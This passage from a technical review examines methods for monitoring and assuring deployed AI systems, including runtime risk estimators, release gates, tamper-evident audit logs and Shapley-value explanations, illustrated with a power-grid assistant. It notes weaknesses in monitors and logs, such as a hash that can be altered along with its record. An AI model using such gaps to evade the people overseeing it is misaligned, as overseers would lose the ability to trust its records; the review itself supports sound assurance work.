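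They then compared the predictions with 608 runs across 46 scenes, which included bad weather, overly bright images and blurred or partly blocked cameras. The car averaged 0.829 collisions per minute, with about 500 in total. Estimated and observed collisions rose together, although ReSonAte overestimated the rate when it predicted more than one collision per minute. A few of the scenes also seem to have supplied data for the barrier estimates, so the test may not have been fully independent.

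The researchers compared ReSonAte with a constant rate of 0.829, which they could choose only because they already knew the results. The logarithm of the probability of the observed collisions was −740.7 with the constant rate and −709.8 with ReSonAte's changing rate. The paper calls the difference of 30.9 a likelihood ratio, but the ratio is e^30.9, or about 26 trillion. It is so large because it combines 608 runs. On average, ReSonAte gave each run's result about 5% more probability than the constant rate did.

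The risk calculation took 0.3 milliseconds, but running the monitors that supplied its inputs lengthened each control cycle from 24 to 217 milliseconds. That delay could matter for a car, but much less for a grid operator who has minutes to decide.

A second, preliminary experiment simulated an underwater vehicle and estimated the probabilities from 350 simulations. In one run, a thruster's efficiency fell to 60%, and the estimated chance of a collision rose to 0.25. The estimate fell to 0.15 after the control software redistributed the work among the thrusters. Hartsell and colleagues had not yet checked these estimates against a large number of runs.

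### Risk learned from behaviour

In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose a way to estimate risk without a list of hazards. CENTRY treats the monitored AI as a black box. It observes only the AI's inputs and actions, and can change the AI's configuration through an agreed interface.

CENTRY attributes risk to a system's datasets, its hardware, and its model or algorithm. Each has a risk state that changes slowly and cannot be observed directly. A fourth hidden state represents the fast-changing interaction between the AI and its surroundings, which lets CENTRY distinguish a brief change in behaviour from a lasting problem. CENTRY keeps a probability distribution over every hidden state and converts the distributions for datasets, hardware and model into ratings between 0 and 1.

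It updates them in a repeating cycle:

1. **Surprise:** CENTRY compares the latest behaviour with its forecast. Surprise is −log(p), where p is the probability that it had given to what happened.
2. **Explanation:** It works out which hidden states best account for the behaviour so far, updates the ratings and selects an intervention if a rating is above its limit.
3. **Learning:** It adjusts its model of the AI and its policy for choosing interventions.
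4. **Prediction:** It forecasts the next interaction under the new configuration.

Because surprise does not measure risk, CENTRY updates its explanation at every step, and high surprise only prompts further investigation. An unexpected action may be harmless, and an AI that has given dangerous advice since its first day may be entirely predictable.

Before deployment, developers set starting estimates from what they know about each part, such as where the data came from or how robust the model is. They can also train CENTRY on past cases in which experiments, audits or incident investigations identified the cause of a behaviour. New cases from operation remain provisional until other evidence supports the explanation, so that CENTRY is not trained on its own unconfirmed explanations.

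When a rating rises too high, CENTRY can remove an unreliable data source, limit computing power or planning distance, switch to a safer model, or require human approval. Its policy weighs expected surprise and excess risk against the downsides of intervening. Some of these measures could backfire on a grid. For example, an assistant that planned less far ahead might miss an overload it would otherwise have predicted. Switching models would also put a different version into service, so developers would need test evidence for every configuration CENTRY could select.

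### One surprising answer

Banerjee and Raju illustrate the cycle with an assistant that answers clinicians' questions about medicines. When asked about taking two drugs together, the assistant replies confidently, without sources, that no special review or monitoring is needed. CENTRY had predicted a 4% chance of such an answer and a 96% chance of a cautious one. The surprise is −log(0.04) = 3.22, which is above the threshold of 2.50, so CENTRY flags the answer for investigation. If that forecast was right, about 4% of answers to such questions would be flagged even when nothing had changed.

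In this example, each rating is the probability that a hidden state is above zero.

| Part | Mean of hidden state | Standard deviation | Rating | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.977 | 0.3 |
| Hardware | −0.57 | 0.25 | 0.011 | 0.2 |
| Model | −0.45 | 0.25 | 0.036 | 0.2 |

Only the dataset rating exceeds its limit. Because that rating is also above 0.90, CENTRY applies the strongest of three options, which disables a source of doubtful origin and requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant gives a confident answer. The model predicts that the hidden state will then average −0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.195, which lowers the rating to about 0.02. When the clinician later asks the same question, the assistant recommends a careful review.

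Banerjee and Raju assumed all of these values, including the improvement after the intervention. The example shows how the calculations fit together, but the paper reports no test on a real system. A rating also gives little information about harm, because the 0.977 is the probability that an abstract quantity is positive. It would be the same whether a wrong answer risked mild discomfort or death.

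### Risk budgets and the three-way split

CENTRY measures risk as expected harm and divides the total, R, into three parts:

R ≈ R(data) + R(hardware) + R(model)

A risk budget sets the highest acceptable value for each term. If any term exceeds its budget, CENTRY should act, even if the total is still acceptable.

Splitting expected harm between parts of a system is hard to justify when problems interact. Suppose outdated network data alone would cause 2 units of expected harm a year and a slow computer alone would cause 1, but the two together cause 9. If CENTRY assigns the extra 6 units to the data, the split is 8 for the data and 1 for the computer; if it assigns them to the computer, the split is 2 and 7. With a risk budget of 5 units for each part, CENTRY would change the data in the first case and the computer in the second. Either change would remove most of the harm, so the result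 would not show which split was right.

Banerjee and Raju acknowledge this, describing the split as an operational allocation for estimating risk and setting budgets. They do not claim that the parts are causally independent or that behaviour alone can separate them. The chosen rating and calibration procedure determines which part each interaction is assigned to. One theorem gives exact shares, but only if multiplying all three ratings by the same number multiplies total risk by that number. If a risk depends on two faults coinciding and is proportional to the product of their ratings, it does not meet this condition, because doubling the ratings quadruples the risk.

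For the grid assistant, the split also leaves out the operator. Banerjee and Raju say developers could add terms for human oversight, the deployment context and outside tools. Without them, CENTRY could attribute harm to the data or the model when an overworked operator failed to prevent it.

### What the theorems establish

The paper contains 28 theorems. Some add little, such as one showing that CENTRY acts only on information it already has. The table gives the results that matter most for safety.

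| Result | Main assumptions |
|---|---|
| All three budgets hold over a chosen period with a stated probability | Estimated chances of exceeding each budget are accurate to within a known margin, and interventions can keep them low enough |
| Excess in the risk ratings stays bounded on average in the long run | Expected excess shrinks by a fixed fraction at every step, apart from a limited error |
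| Ratings approach the true risks | The model recovers the hidden states from behaviour, and the ratings convert them to risk correctly |
| CENTRY can identify which part has changed | Each part leaves a distinct trace in behaviour, and the relationship is approximately linear with Gaussian noise |
| Expected detection delay has a limit | The system is linear and Gaussian, and the estimator knows the size of the change from the moment it happens |

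The budget guarantee is hard to meet. Suppose the grid company wants 95% confidence that all three budgets will hold for 30 one-minute steps. Dividing the permitted 5% equally leaves 0.056% for each part at each step, and the error in the estimated probability must fit within that. Confirming a rate this low from failure-free trials alone would take about 5,400 trials. The company would also need to know when each part's true risk had exceeded its budget, but true risk is hidden by definition and depends on how someone allocated the interactions.

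Identifying the source of a problem could be more practical. If a fault shifts the observed behaviour by one standard deviation of the noise, Banerjee and Raju's formula requires about 40 independent observations to choose between two possible sources with 95% confidence. If the shift is a tenth as large, it requires about 4,000. Consecutive readings are not independent, so collecting that many independent observations could take a long time.

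The limit on detection delay is weaker than it sounds, because its proof assumes that the estimator correctly uses the new conditions from the moment they begin. In service, the estimator would first have to detect the change. Banerjee and Raju say that assumptions such as calibration and effective intervention need evidence from each deployment.

### Measuring risk with a few true labels

Prediction-powered risk monitoring has a narrower purpose, which is to detect whether a model's average error or loss has risen by more than an acceptable amount. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) proposed continuous tests that ignore harmless changes in the data, but these tests need the correct answers for at least some cases, possibly after a delay. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*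 (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of correct answers needed by adding labels from another model.

The basic estimate is

average error according to the automatic labels + average correction from the checked cases

Suppose an automatic checker labels 2.0% of 10,000 recommendations from the grid assistant as flawed. Engineers also examine 200 other recommendations, chosen at random, and find flaws in six, but the checker flags only three of those. The three it misses are 1.5% of the sample, so the corrected estimate of the flaw rate is 2.0% + 1.5% = 3.5%. Its standard error is about 0.9 percentage points, compared with 1.2 if the engineers used only their 200 results. Engineers need to examine fewer cases when the checker agrees with them more closely.

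Zhang and colleagues calculate a lower limit on the current risk that remains valid however often someone checks it. They raise an alarm when this limit exceeds an upper limit on the original risk plus a tolerance. If the upper limit on the original risk were 1.5% and the tolerance 1 percentage point, the alarm threshold would be 2.5%. The estimated current risk in the example is 3.5%, but an ordinary 95% lower limit is about 2.1%, so there would be no alarm yet. The method guarantees a low rate of false alarms even with a poor automatic checker, but it doesn't guarantee prompt detection. Their applications include telecommunications monitoring.

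| | ReSonAte | CENTRY | Prediction-powered monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main input | Listed hazards, barriers and current conditions | Observed behaviour and past cases with known causes | Recent cases, a few with true labels |
| Output | Current rate of a specified harm | Ratings for data, hardware and model | Lower limit on average risk |
| Source of the problem | Shown by the diagram | Inferred, if each part leaves a distinct trace | Not identified |
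| Evidence | Simulated vehicles | Theorems and an invented example | Proof that limits false alarms |

The methods could work together. ReSonAte could warn the operator during a heatwave, and engineers could use prediction-powered monitoring to check over several weeks whether the assistant had become less reliable. CENTRY's ratings might suggest where to look for the cause of any decline, but nothing published so far would justify using them to reconfigure a control-room system automatically.

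### Checking predictions when accidents are rare

ReSonAte's comparison with a constant rate depended on about 500 collisions. A grid company could never wait for that many disconnections. At the rates for an ordinary afternoon, a year would bring about 175 unsafe recommendations, 35 overloads and fewer than two disconnections. Even if the model were right, there would be a 17% chance of no disconnections that year, so a year without one would do little to test the prediction.

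The earlier events are more useful. If the model predicted 35 overloads and 70 occurred, it would clearly be wrong. The company could also compare the number of rejected recommendations with the predicted number, if its records showed which ones had been unsafe. These checks would test the threat rates and prevention barriers but would not show whether barriers fail together.

Simulator drills could test that. In the heatwave example, operators accept half of the unsafe recommendations, so 100 drills that each began with an unsafe recommendation would lead to about 50 overloads. Operators would fail to relieve about 15 of these overloads if that failure were independent of accepting the recommendation, and about 30 if the same fatigue caused both. A hundred realistic drills would therefore be enough to reveal a dependence this strong.

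Hartsell and colleagues note that random simulations would rarely produce an accident in a more reliable system, so they suggest searching for dangerous combinations of conditions. *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2022) continues this work and uses ReSonAte's barrier probabilities and threat rates, both estimated from calibration data. Developers can simulate heatwaves far more often than they occur and still get valid barrier probabilities for heatwaves. But they have to take the frequency of heatwaves and threats from real operation, or they will overestimate the overall hazard rate.

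For CENTRY, Banerjee and Raju propose changing one part of a test system at a time, for example by degrading its data, restricting its computing power or installing a less robust model. The matching rating should rise while the other two stay fairly stable. They would also compare CENTRY with other intervention policies and with no intervention, and check its predicted budget violations against independently audited outcomes. A trial on a grid would also need to change two parts together, because changing them separately would miss the 6 units of harm that outdated data and a slow computer caused in combination.

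## Turning audit and explanation evidence into a release decision

A release gate can use the grid company's scores for its audit records (92%) and explanations (4.1 out of 5) by requiring a minimum for each, even though neither score is a probability of safety.

*Risk-Based AI Assurance Framework* (Muhammad and Yow, 2026) proposes a release gate that gives each system three scores between 0 and 1, for how risky it is, how well its records let others trace what it did, and how good its explanations are. The riskiest systems need the best records and explanations before an organisation can release them.

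### Scoring the risk

The governance risk score starts with the likelihood L and impact I of a failure:

severity = 1 − e^(−k × L × I)

The constant k sets how quickly severity rises. The risk score is a weighted average of severity and five other ratings. *CORTEX* (Muhammad, Yow and colleagues, 2025) had already used this structure in a scoring method based on more than 1,200 recorded AI incidents.

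The curve makes high risks harder to distinguish, although Muhammad and Yow write that it helps to distinguish between them. With k = 3, raising L × I from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.19 to severity, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds only 0.02. Rare disasters also get low severity scores. If L is a probability of 0.001, severity cannot exceed 0.003 however bad the blackout would be, and the other five ratings determine the result.

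Each organisation sets its own weights. Suppose two managers at the grid company agree on every rating for the assistant but prefer different weights. All the figures are invented.

| Part of the score | Rating | First manager's weight | Second manager's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Context, such as how critical the sector is | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Governance obligations | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
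| Technical exposure, such as openings for attackers | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Uncertain or hostile operating conditions | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Risk remaining after controls | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| **Risk score** | | **0.78** | **0.88** |

The first score puts the assistant in the "high" risk tier and the second in the "critical" tier. If the assistant scored 0.82 for traceability and 0.72 for explainability, only the first manager could release it. Muhammad and Yow recommend varying the weights to see whether the decision changes. The decision would change here, so the company would have to justify its choice of weights before relying on the gate.

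The owner of a scoring scheme can also change the weights later, which could change an AI service's score even if the service stays the same. The Cloud Security Alliance, for example, is reducing the weight of security in its RiskRubric scores from 25% to 20% and giving 16% to a new category for whether a service stays within its intended scope.

Controls have little effect on the risk score. Under the first manager's weights, eliminating all the remaining risk would lower it only from 0.78 to 0.73. *Enterprise GRC Platform* (2026) describes the same weakness in the common five-by-five matrix of likelihood and impact, where going from no controls to the best available changes the score by less than 3 points out of 25. A CSIRO article on a framework for government agencies separates the risks inherent in a use of AI from those that better design can reduce, which makes it easier to see what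 the controls have achieved.

The ratings are partly subjective. *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective* (2026) warns that organisations tend to underestimate risk and proposes replacing estimates of likelihood and impact with criteria an assessor can observe.

### Scoring the records and explanations

The traceability index is the average of five equally weighted ratings:

- provenance and versions of the datasets
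- versions of the model and its configuration
- logs and audit trails
- control points, such as deployment approvals and rollback triggers
- success in reproducing results under the same conditions

The explainability index has six parts. Two count for 20% each: faithfulness to the model's behaviour, and storage of explanations for later checking. The other four count for 15% each: stability when the input changes slightly, coverage of the relevant outputs, usefulness to the people making decisions, and consistency between training runs. The operators' score of 4.1 out of 5 would be evidence only of usefulness. Muhammad and Yow give no credit for merely producing explanations, because an unfaithful one could make people trust the system too much.

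The gate compares both indices with the minimums for the system's risk tier. A sandbox is an isolated environment for testing.

| Risk score | Tier | Minimum traceability | Minimum explainability | If both are met | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 or more | Critical | 0.80 | 0.75 | Deploy with continuous monitoring and audits | Block |
| 0.70 to 0.84 | High | 0.70 | 0.70 | Deploy with controls | Block |
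| 0.50 to 0.69 | Moderate | 0.60 | 0.60 | Pilot or controlled rollout | Sandbox |
| 0.30 to 0.49 | Low | 0.50 | 0.50 | Limited or internal use | Sandbox |
| Below 0.30 | Minimal | None | None | Research sandbox only | Research sandbox only |

One of the five worked cases is a biometric access system with strong evidence. Its risk score of 0.88 puts it in the critical tier. Its traceability of 0.86 is above the minimum and its explainability of 0.75 is exactly at the minimum, so the gate allows deployment with continuous audits. If its stability rating fell by 0.10, explainability would fall by 0.015 and the gate would block the system, even if traceability were perfect.

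Muhammad and Yow call this a bottleneck principle, in which the weaker index limits readiness. However, the critical tier sets a different minimum for each index, so the weaker index does not always decide whether a system passes. A system that scores 0.78 for traceability and 0.90 for explainability would fail, while one that scores 0.80 and 0.76 would pass.

The principle also doesn't extend to the components of the two indices, because each index is an average. A system with no logs or audit trail, but full marks for everything else, would score 0.80 for traceability and could pass in the critical tier. A system whose explanations had nothing to do with how the model worked could also pass, because it would still score 0.80 for explainability. Setting a minimum for each component would prevent both results.

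### Higher scores for riskier systems

Muhammad and Yow combine the risk score and the weaker index into a final "assurance adequacy score". The results in their worked cases match this formula:

score = √(risk score × weaker index)

For the access system, this gives √(0.88 × 0.75) = 0.81. But with equal evidence, a riskier system gets a higher score. If the weaker index is 0.8, a system with a risk score of 0.9 gets 0.85, and one with a risk score of 0.4 gets 0.57. Without the square root, the scores would be 0.72 and 0.32, so the riskier system would still score higher.

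Muhammad and Yow describe the result as a risk-weighted measure of readiness, but do not explain why more risk should make a system readier. Elsewhere they state that higher risk reduces the score, which contradicts the formula. The error does not affect release decisions, because their algorithm uses only the risk tier and the two indices, but it would matter if a company ranked its systems by the final score. The margin by which each index exceeds its minimum would be a more useful figure.

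The gate has a similar problem, because it grants broader permission as risk rises, until the evidence no longer meets the minimums. Two of the worked cases involve the same intrusion-detection software, with traceability of 0.714 and explainability of 0.735 in both. As a laboratory prototype, the software has a risk score of 0.62, and the gate allows only a pilot or controlled rollout. In an operational security centre, its risk score is 0.83, and the gate allows deployment with controls. With the same evidence, a risk score of 0.40 would restrict it to limited or internal use, and a score of 0.20 would restrict it to a research sandbox.

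Muhammad and Yow explain that systems in the lowest tier have minimal risk but also almost no controls. The algorithm does not check whether that is true, so a harmless tool for formatting maintenance reports would stay in the sandbox even if its records were perfect. The tiers make more sense as descriptions of how widely an organisation already intends to use a system, since a prototype's risk is low partly because it stays in the laboratory. The organisation would then have to recalculate the risk score for each new setting.

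All five cases are demonstrations, and none involves a production system. Muhammad and Yow leave testing whether the gate's decisions predict incidents for future work, so there is no evidence yet that 0.80 is a better minimum than 0.70 or 0.90.

### What an audit trail has to hold

Suppose a line overloads at 15:50, eight minutes after an operator followed the grid assistant's advice. An investigator would need several kinds of record.

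| Record | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| Version of the network data, and the readings received with their times | Did the assistant have an accurate, current picture of the grid? |
| Versions of the model and software, settings and random seed | Can someone repeat the calculation? |
| Recommendation, risk estimate and explanation as displayed | What information did the operator have? |
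| Alarms, and any periods when a monitor was off | Did the operator get a warning, and how early? |
| Operator's response, with the reason for any override | Did the operator accept, change or reject the advice? |
| Approvals, access and configuration changes | Who put this version into service? |

A language model may give a different answer when rerun, even with the same random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), and the vendor may have withdrawn the version that was used. The log therefore has to contain the original output as well as the means of reproducing it.

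Overrides need follow-up because a 10% rejection rate, for example, could mean that operators are catching errors or that they distrust good advice. Engineers can find out which by checking a sample of both rejected and accepted recommendations. The results would also provide the count of unsafe recommendations that ReSonAte's risk estimates need.

The company can store a cryptographic hash of each record to make tampering detectable. A hash is a short code calculated from the record, and in practice any change to the record produces a different code. Someone who can alter both the record and its stored hash could still hide a change. A digital signature prevents this as long as the attacker does not have the private signing key.

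If each record contains the hash of the previous one, deleting a record from the middle breaks the chain and reveals the deletion. Deleting the most recent records leaves the chain intact, so an outside organisation should regularly receive a copy of the latest hash. None of these measures can correct a false sensor reading, which would remain in the log exactly as the assistant received it.

### Repeating the decision after each change

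A release decision applies to the version that engineers tested. DNV's *AssuranceOps* treats assurance as work that continues throughout a system's life, because developers often retrain AI models and the data those models encounter changes. Each retrained model needs new statistical evidence. Supporting a claimed failure rate below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 independent, failure-free trials, so a company that replaced its model every month would have to run about 100 trials a day.

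Some evidence may remain valid after a change. A new screen layout for the grid assistant would require new trials with operators but would not affect the tests of its risk model. Retraining the risk model would require new tests of its accuracy and calibration, and of whether the explanations are faithful. Operators might also need new trials if the retrained model made different kinds of mistakes.

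Zhao (2026), in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, proposes software that works out which checks to repeat. The Composable Assurance Framework stores evidence in formal safety assertions, which are machine-readable records that each connect one claim to one component. An assertion contains:

- the property claimed, with a description in ordinary language
- the metric and its value
- the evidence, including a hash of the component
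- the context in which the claim is valid

For example, one assertion records that an image classifier was 85% accurate under a specified type of attack, using a particular dataset and software version. If someone changes the classifier, its hash no longer matches the recorded one. For the grid assistant, this check would help confirm that the version in service is the one engineers tested.

Rules then determine how the assertions combine. An aggregation rule gives a value for a system made of parallel components. If two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote, Zhao suggests taking the lower score, 0.6, as a conservative estimate for the system. But this estimate is not conservative if the system is right only when both models are right, because its accuracy is then at most 0.6 and could be as low as 0.4.

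A dependency rule makes one claim conditional on another. For instance, the software can reject a model's performance results unless its training finished properly.

A propagation rule updates a claim when a component changes. In Zhao's main example, a chatbot's knowledge base contains 8,000 documents with a factual accuracy of 0.95. Developers add 2,000 documents with an accuracy of 0.80, and the software calculates the new value as a weighted average:

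(8,000 × 0.95 + 2,000 × 0.80) / 10,000 = 0.92

This is the average accuracy of the documents, but users may consult some much more than others. If the new documents described a rebuilt substation and supplied 60% of the information that grid operators retrieved, the average accuracy of what they retrieved would be only 0.86.

The framework stores the connections between assertions as a graph. When a component changes, the software uses the graph to find everything that depends on it, repeats those checks and reuses the other results. It then compares the assertions with a safety policy and returns "go" or "no go". Reusing results saves work, but a missing connection is dangerous. If nobody recorded that the assistant's explanations depend on its knowledge base, the software would keep accepting old explanation tests after the documents in it had changed.

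Checks continue after release. In the example, a monitoring service tests 1,000 of the chatbot's answers and finds that the error rate has risen from 2% to 5%. The policy requires an alert above 3% and a rollback to the previous version above 4%. The sample is large enough to show that the rate is above 3%, but the case for a rollback is less certain because the 95% confidence interval, about 3.7% to 6.4%, includes 4%.

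Zhao presents the chatbot as a proof of concept. The example shows how the rules work, but the figures are illustrative and there is no comparison with human reviewers or another release process.

### Trustworthy AI Posture

In *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, Lupo, Vo and Locke (2026) also want to repeat assurance automatically. They borrow the idea of "posture" from cybersecurity, where companies continuously check whether their security controls are working. Their method separates the policy from the procedure for testing it, so a company could apply the same procedure to different countries' rules.

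The evidence is organised as a tree, with a claim that management is accountable for at the top and objectives, risks and tests at successive levels below. Each test result is a success or a failure, and a test's score is its share of successes. The score at each higher level is a weighted average of the scores below it. The organisation chooses the weights and the minimum score for each level. It runs the assessment on a schedule or after an event such as a model update.

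In one example, a company checks every day whether its model's performance has drifted. Over 20 days the score is 0.90, or 18 successes. The minimum for this risk is 0.95, so the software records a failure that someone has to correct. But the overall claim is still rated green, because that requires only 0.90. A manager who looked only at the colour would not know about the failure.

Lupo and colleagues describe the calculation in two ways. In this example, each level passes its score upwards, but elsewhere they write that each level passes on its result as a success or failure. Under the second rule, the failed risk would contribute zero and the overall claim would be red. Anyone using the method would have to decide which rule applies before relying on the colours.

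A longer example applies the method to Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, at a fictitious firm with 2,000 employees. Protection of data has 60% of the weight, and resistance to manipulation and abuse has 40%. Logging of interactions makes up 20% of the data branch. If logging failed completely and everything else was perfect, the total score would be

1 − 0.60 × 0.20 = 0.88

Under the bands from the drift example, this would be amber, an acceptable deviation that may need monitoring. The firm could therefore keep using an assistant whose actions nobody could reconstruct. For an assistant in a grid control room, logging should be a separate requirement that other scores cannot offset.

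Lupo and colleagues also compared 13 existing frameworks for auditing or assuring AI. They rated each framework's governance, operations and audit on a scale from 0 to 5, where level 4 meant ready for continuous assurance. None of the 13 reached level 4 in all three areas. Their own framework did, but they designed both the framework and the scale. The ratings measure what a framework specifies, so they cannot show whether systems rated green have fewer failures.

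### Judgements an automatic gate cannot make

Software can check that a score is above a minimum, but not whether the test was a good one. For the grid assistant, someone has to judge whether the simulator drills resembled real emergencies and whether the list of hazards is complete. Zhao proposes an attestation for matters that metrics cannot settle, in which an expert writes a review and signs it digitally. The gate does not open without it. The software can verify the signature but not how carefully the expert examined the evidence.

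When evidence conflicts, Zhao suggests using the worst result, weighting the sources by how much the organisation trusts them, or referring the decision to a person. Using the worst result suits a safety limit. But if one test shows a high failure rate because its data was wrong, an engineer needs to find the mistake before the result can count for or against the system.

Blocking a release or restoring an old version can also increase risk. Zhao attributes the chatbot's errors to users asking about topics that its knowledge base covered poorly. The previous version might handle those topics no better, so the automatic rollback might not help.

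The grid company could face a similar choice after rebuilding a substation. Suppose the limit is one unsafe recommendation in 1,000. The updated assistant makes one in 800, so the gate blocks it. The old version, which has not been updated for the new layout, now makes one in 200. If the company keeps the old version, operators will receive four times as many unsafe recommendations as they would from the updated one. The company could also switch off both versions, but whether that is safer depends on how well operators can manage the new layout without advice.

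## Explaining how inputs act together in telecoms, power and water networks

Muhammad and Yow's explainability index is higher when explanations are faithful to the model's behaviour. An explanation that gives each input a single score can be less faithful when inputs act together, as heat and a line outage did in the earlier overload example.

### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, use them to divide a model's prediction among its inputs, a method called SHAP. According to *A Defense-Aware Explainable AI Framework for Feature-Level Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), engineers have applied SHAP to power-system stability, voltage-related control of solar installations and risk diagnosis on transmission lines.

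Suppose the grid assistant's risk model predicts these chances that a line will overload:

| Conditions | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Normal | 0.05 |
| Surge in wind generation | 0.10 |
| Neighbouring line out of service | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.60 |

Together, the surge and the outage raise the risk by 0.55. Each one's share depends on which is counted first, because the first adds 0.05 and the second adds 0.50. The Shapley value averages an input's contribution over all possible orders, so each input receives (0.05 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.275.

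For M inputs, the formula for input i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [f(S and i) − f(S)]

The sum covers every group S of inputs that leaves out i. The term f(S) is the prediction when only the inputs in S are known, and the fraction is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i. The example treats an unknown input as normal. Lundberg and colleagues instead average the model's predictions over data that match the known inputs, so their scores also depend on which data are used.

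*The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (2019) lists four conditions that only the Shapley value meets:

- The scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline.
- Inputs with identical effects get equal scores.
- An input that never changes the prediction gets zero.
- If a model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs.

### The interaction between two inputs

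The interaction is the part of the increase that neither input produces alone:

f(both) − f(surge) − f(outage) + f(normal) = 0.60 − 0.10 − 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.45

More than four fifths of the increase therefore comes from the combination. When a model has other inputs, the interaction is a weighted average of this difference over all groups of those inputs. Lundberg and colleagues split the interaction equally between the two inputs, so each gets 0.225. Each input has a main effect of 0.275 − 0.225 = 0.05, and the two main effects and two interaction shares add up to 0.55.

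The original Shapley interaction index instead keeps ordinary Shapley values as the single-input scores. *Faith-Shap* (2022) warns that scores from this index need not add up to the prediction. Here the two single-input scores would be 0.275 each and the interaction score would be 0.45. They total 1.00, although the prediction rises by only 0.55. A control-room display should therefore state whether the single-input scores already include the interaction.

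An operator who saw only the two scores of 0.275 could not tell which of these three models was in use:

| | Combination matters | Effects add up | Either is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk in normal conditions | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Risk with the surge alone | 0.10 | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| Risk with the outage alone | 0.10 | 0.325 | 0.60 |
| Risk with both | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Shapley value of each input | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.275 |
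| Interaction | 0.45 | 0 | −0.55 |

Suppose the operator considers ordering wind farms to reduce their output. Subtracting the wind score from the current risk suggests that the risk would fall to 0.325, but this is correct only if the two effects are additive. If the risk comes mainly from the two conditions combined, it would fall to 0.10. If either condition alone is enough to produce the current risk, it would stay at 0.60.

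Lundberg and colleagues tested whether people find Shapley values natural. They showed 34 online participants a simple decision tree in which a patient with both fever and a cough had a disease risk of 80, compared with an average of 20. When asked to divide the increase of 60 between the symptoms, participants most often chose 30 each, as SHAP does. But the tree gave a high risk only when both symptoms were present, so removing either one would have reduced the risk to about zero. The study did not ask participants to predict the effect of removing a symptom.

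### Why a high score can mislead

Engineers often treat an input with a high score as critical, according to *A Defense-Aware Explainable AI Framework for Feature-Level Vulnerability Analysis*. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this is unreliable. They consider someone who uses an input's score to decide between two possible behaviours of the model, such as whether its output rises or falls when that input increases. For any such rule, in the worst case,

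chance of being right if it rises + chance of being right if it falls ≤ 1

Tossing a coin also gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The result applies to SHAP and to other methods whose scores add up to the prediction and treat separate effects separately. It requires a flexible type of model, such as most neural networks, and comparison data that extend beyond the range of interest. SHAP gives the right answer for a linear model.

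The problem remains even when an explanation shows interactions, because the effect of a single input can also change direction. For example, wind turbines shut down in very high winds. On a stormy day, wind speed could have a large positive score for overload risk compared with an average day, even though a further increase would reduce the predicted risk.

A worst-case theorem does not show how often such mistakes happen, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained 10 neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, changed one input at a time and compared the actual change in output with the change implied by the scores. SHAP performed close to random guessing. Simpler methods that use only small changes around the current case sometimes did better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. None of the datasets came from infrastructure, and tree-based models may behave differently.

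Bilodeau and colleagues recommend testing the model directly. For example, engineers can rerun the risk model with less wind generation to see how its prediction changes. With 10 conditions, each present or absent, 56 runs would cover the baseline, every condition alone and every pair. Covering all combinations would take 1,024 runs.

### Optical networks

A model with 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs of inputs, far more than an operator could read. In *Generative Explainability for Next-Generation Networks*, Rezaei, Ayoub and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn the scores into a short text. They studied an optical network, which carries data as light through glass fibre. Before engineers set up a new connection, a tree-based model predicts the bit error rate (the share of bits that will arrive wrong) from 12 inputs, including the length of the route and how the signal encodes data.

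The researchers drew 40 predictions at random and had the language model DeepSeek-R1 explain each one twice. One prompt contained only the SHAP scores and a simple request. The other also contained the interaction values and detailed instructions. Two senior researchers with experience of explainable AI in optical networks judged the texts independently and in random order, without knowing which prompt had produced each one.

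| | SHAP scores only | With interactions and instructions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96.3% | 97.5% | About 1 judgement in 80 |
| Covered the most important points (scope) | 88.8% | 95.0% | About 5 judgements in 80 |
| Usefulness, from 0 to 5 | 3.77 | 4.38 | 0.61 points |

Rezaei and colleagues report gains of 12.2% in usefulness and 6.2% in scope. The usefulness rating rose by 0.61 points, which is 12.2% of the five-point scale and 16% of the original rating. The difference in correctness is too small to mean much. "Correct" here means only that the text matched the SHAP output, so a text could be correct even if the predicted error rate was wrong or the SHAP scores misrepresented the model.

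The experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from the interaction values, because the second prompt also included an explanation of how to read the scores and instructions to pick out the two or three most important inputs and give practical advice. A third prompt with the same explanation and instructions but no interaction values would have separated the effect of the values from that of the other changes.

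One instruction required the language model to consult the interaction values and revise its conclusion if an input's effect contradicted what engineers would expect. Such an effect can come from a real interaction, but it can also mean that the prediction model has learned something false. In that case, a text that attributes the effect to an interaction would make the error harder to notice.

### False readings on the German grid

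An explanation can also be wrong because the data behind it are wrong. Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) tested this in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML. They used an AI agent that followed electricity demand in Germany and adjusted generation. The agent ran on historical data and did not control a real grid. It kept an estimate of demand and moved it part of the way towards each new reading. Every hour, a language model received the agent's estimates, the latest reading, the forecast and the chosen action, and wrote one sentence explaining the action.

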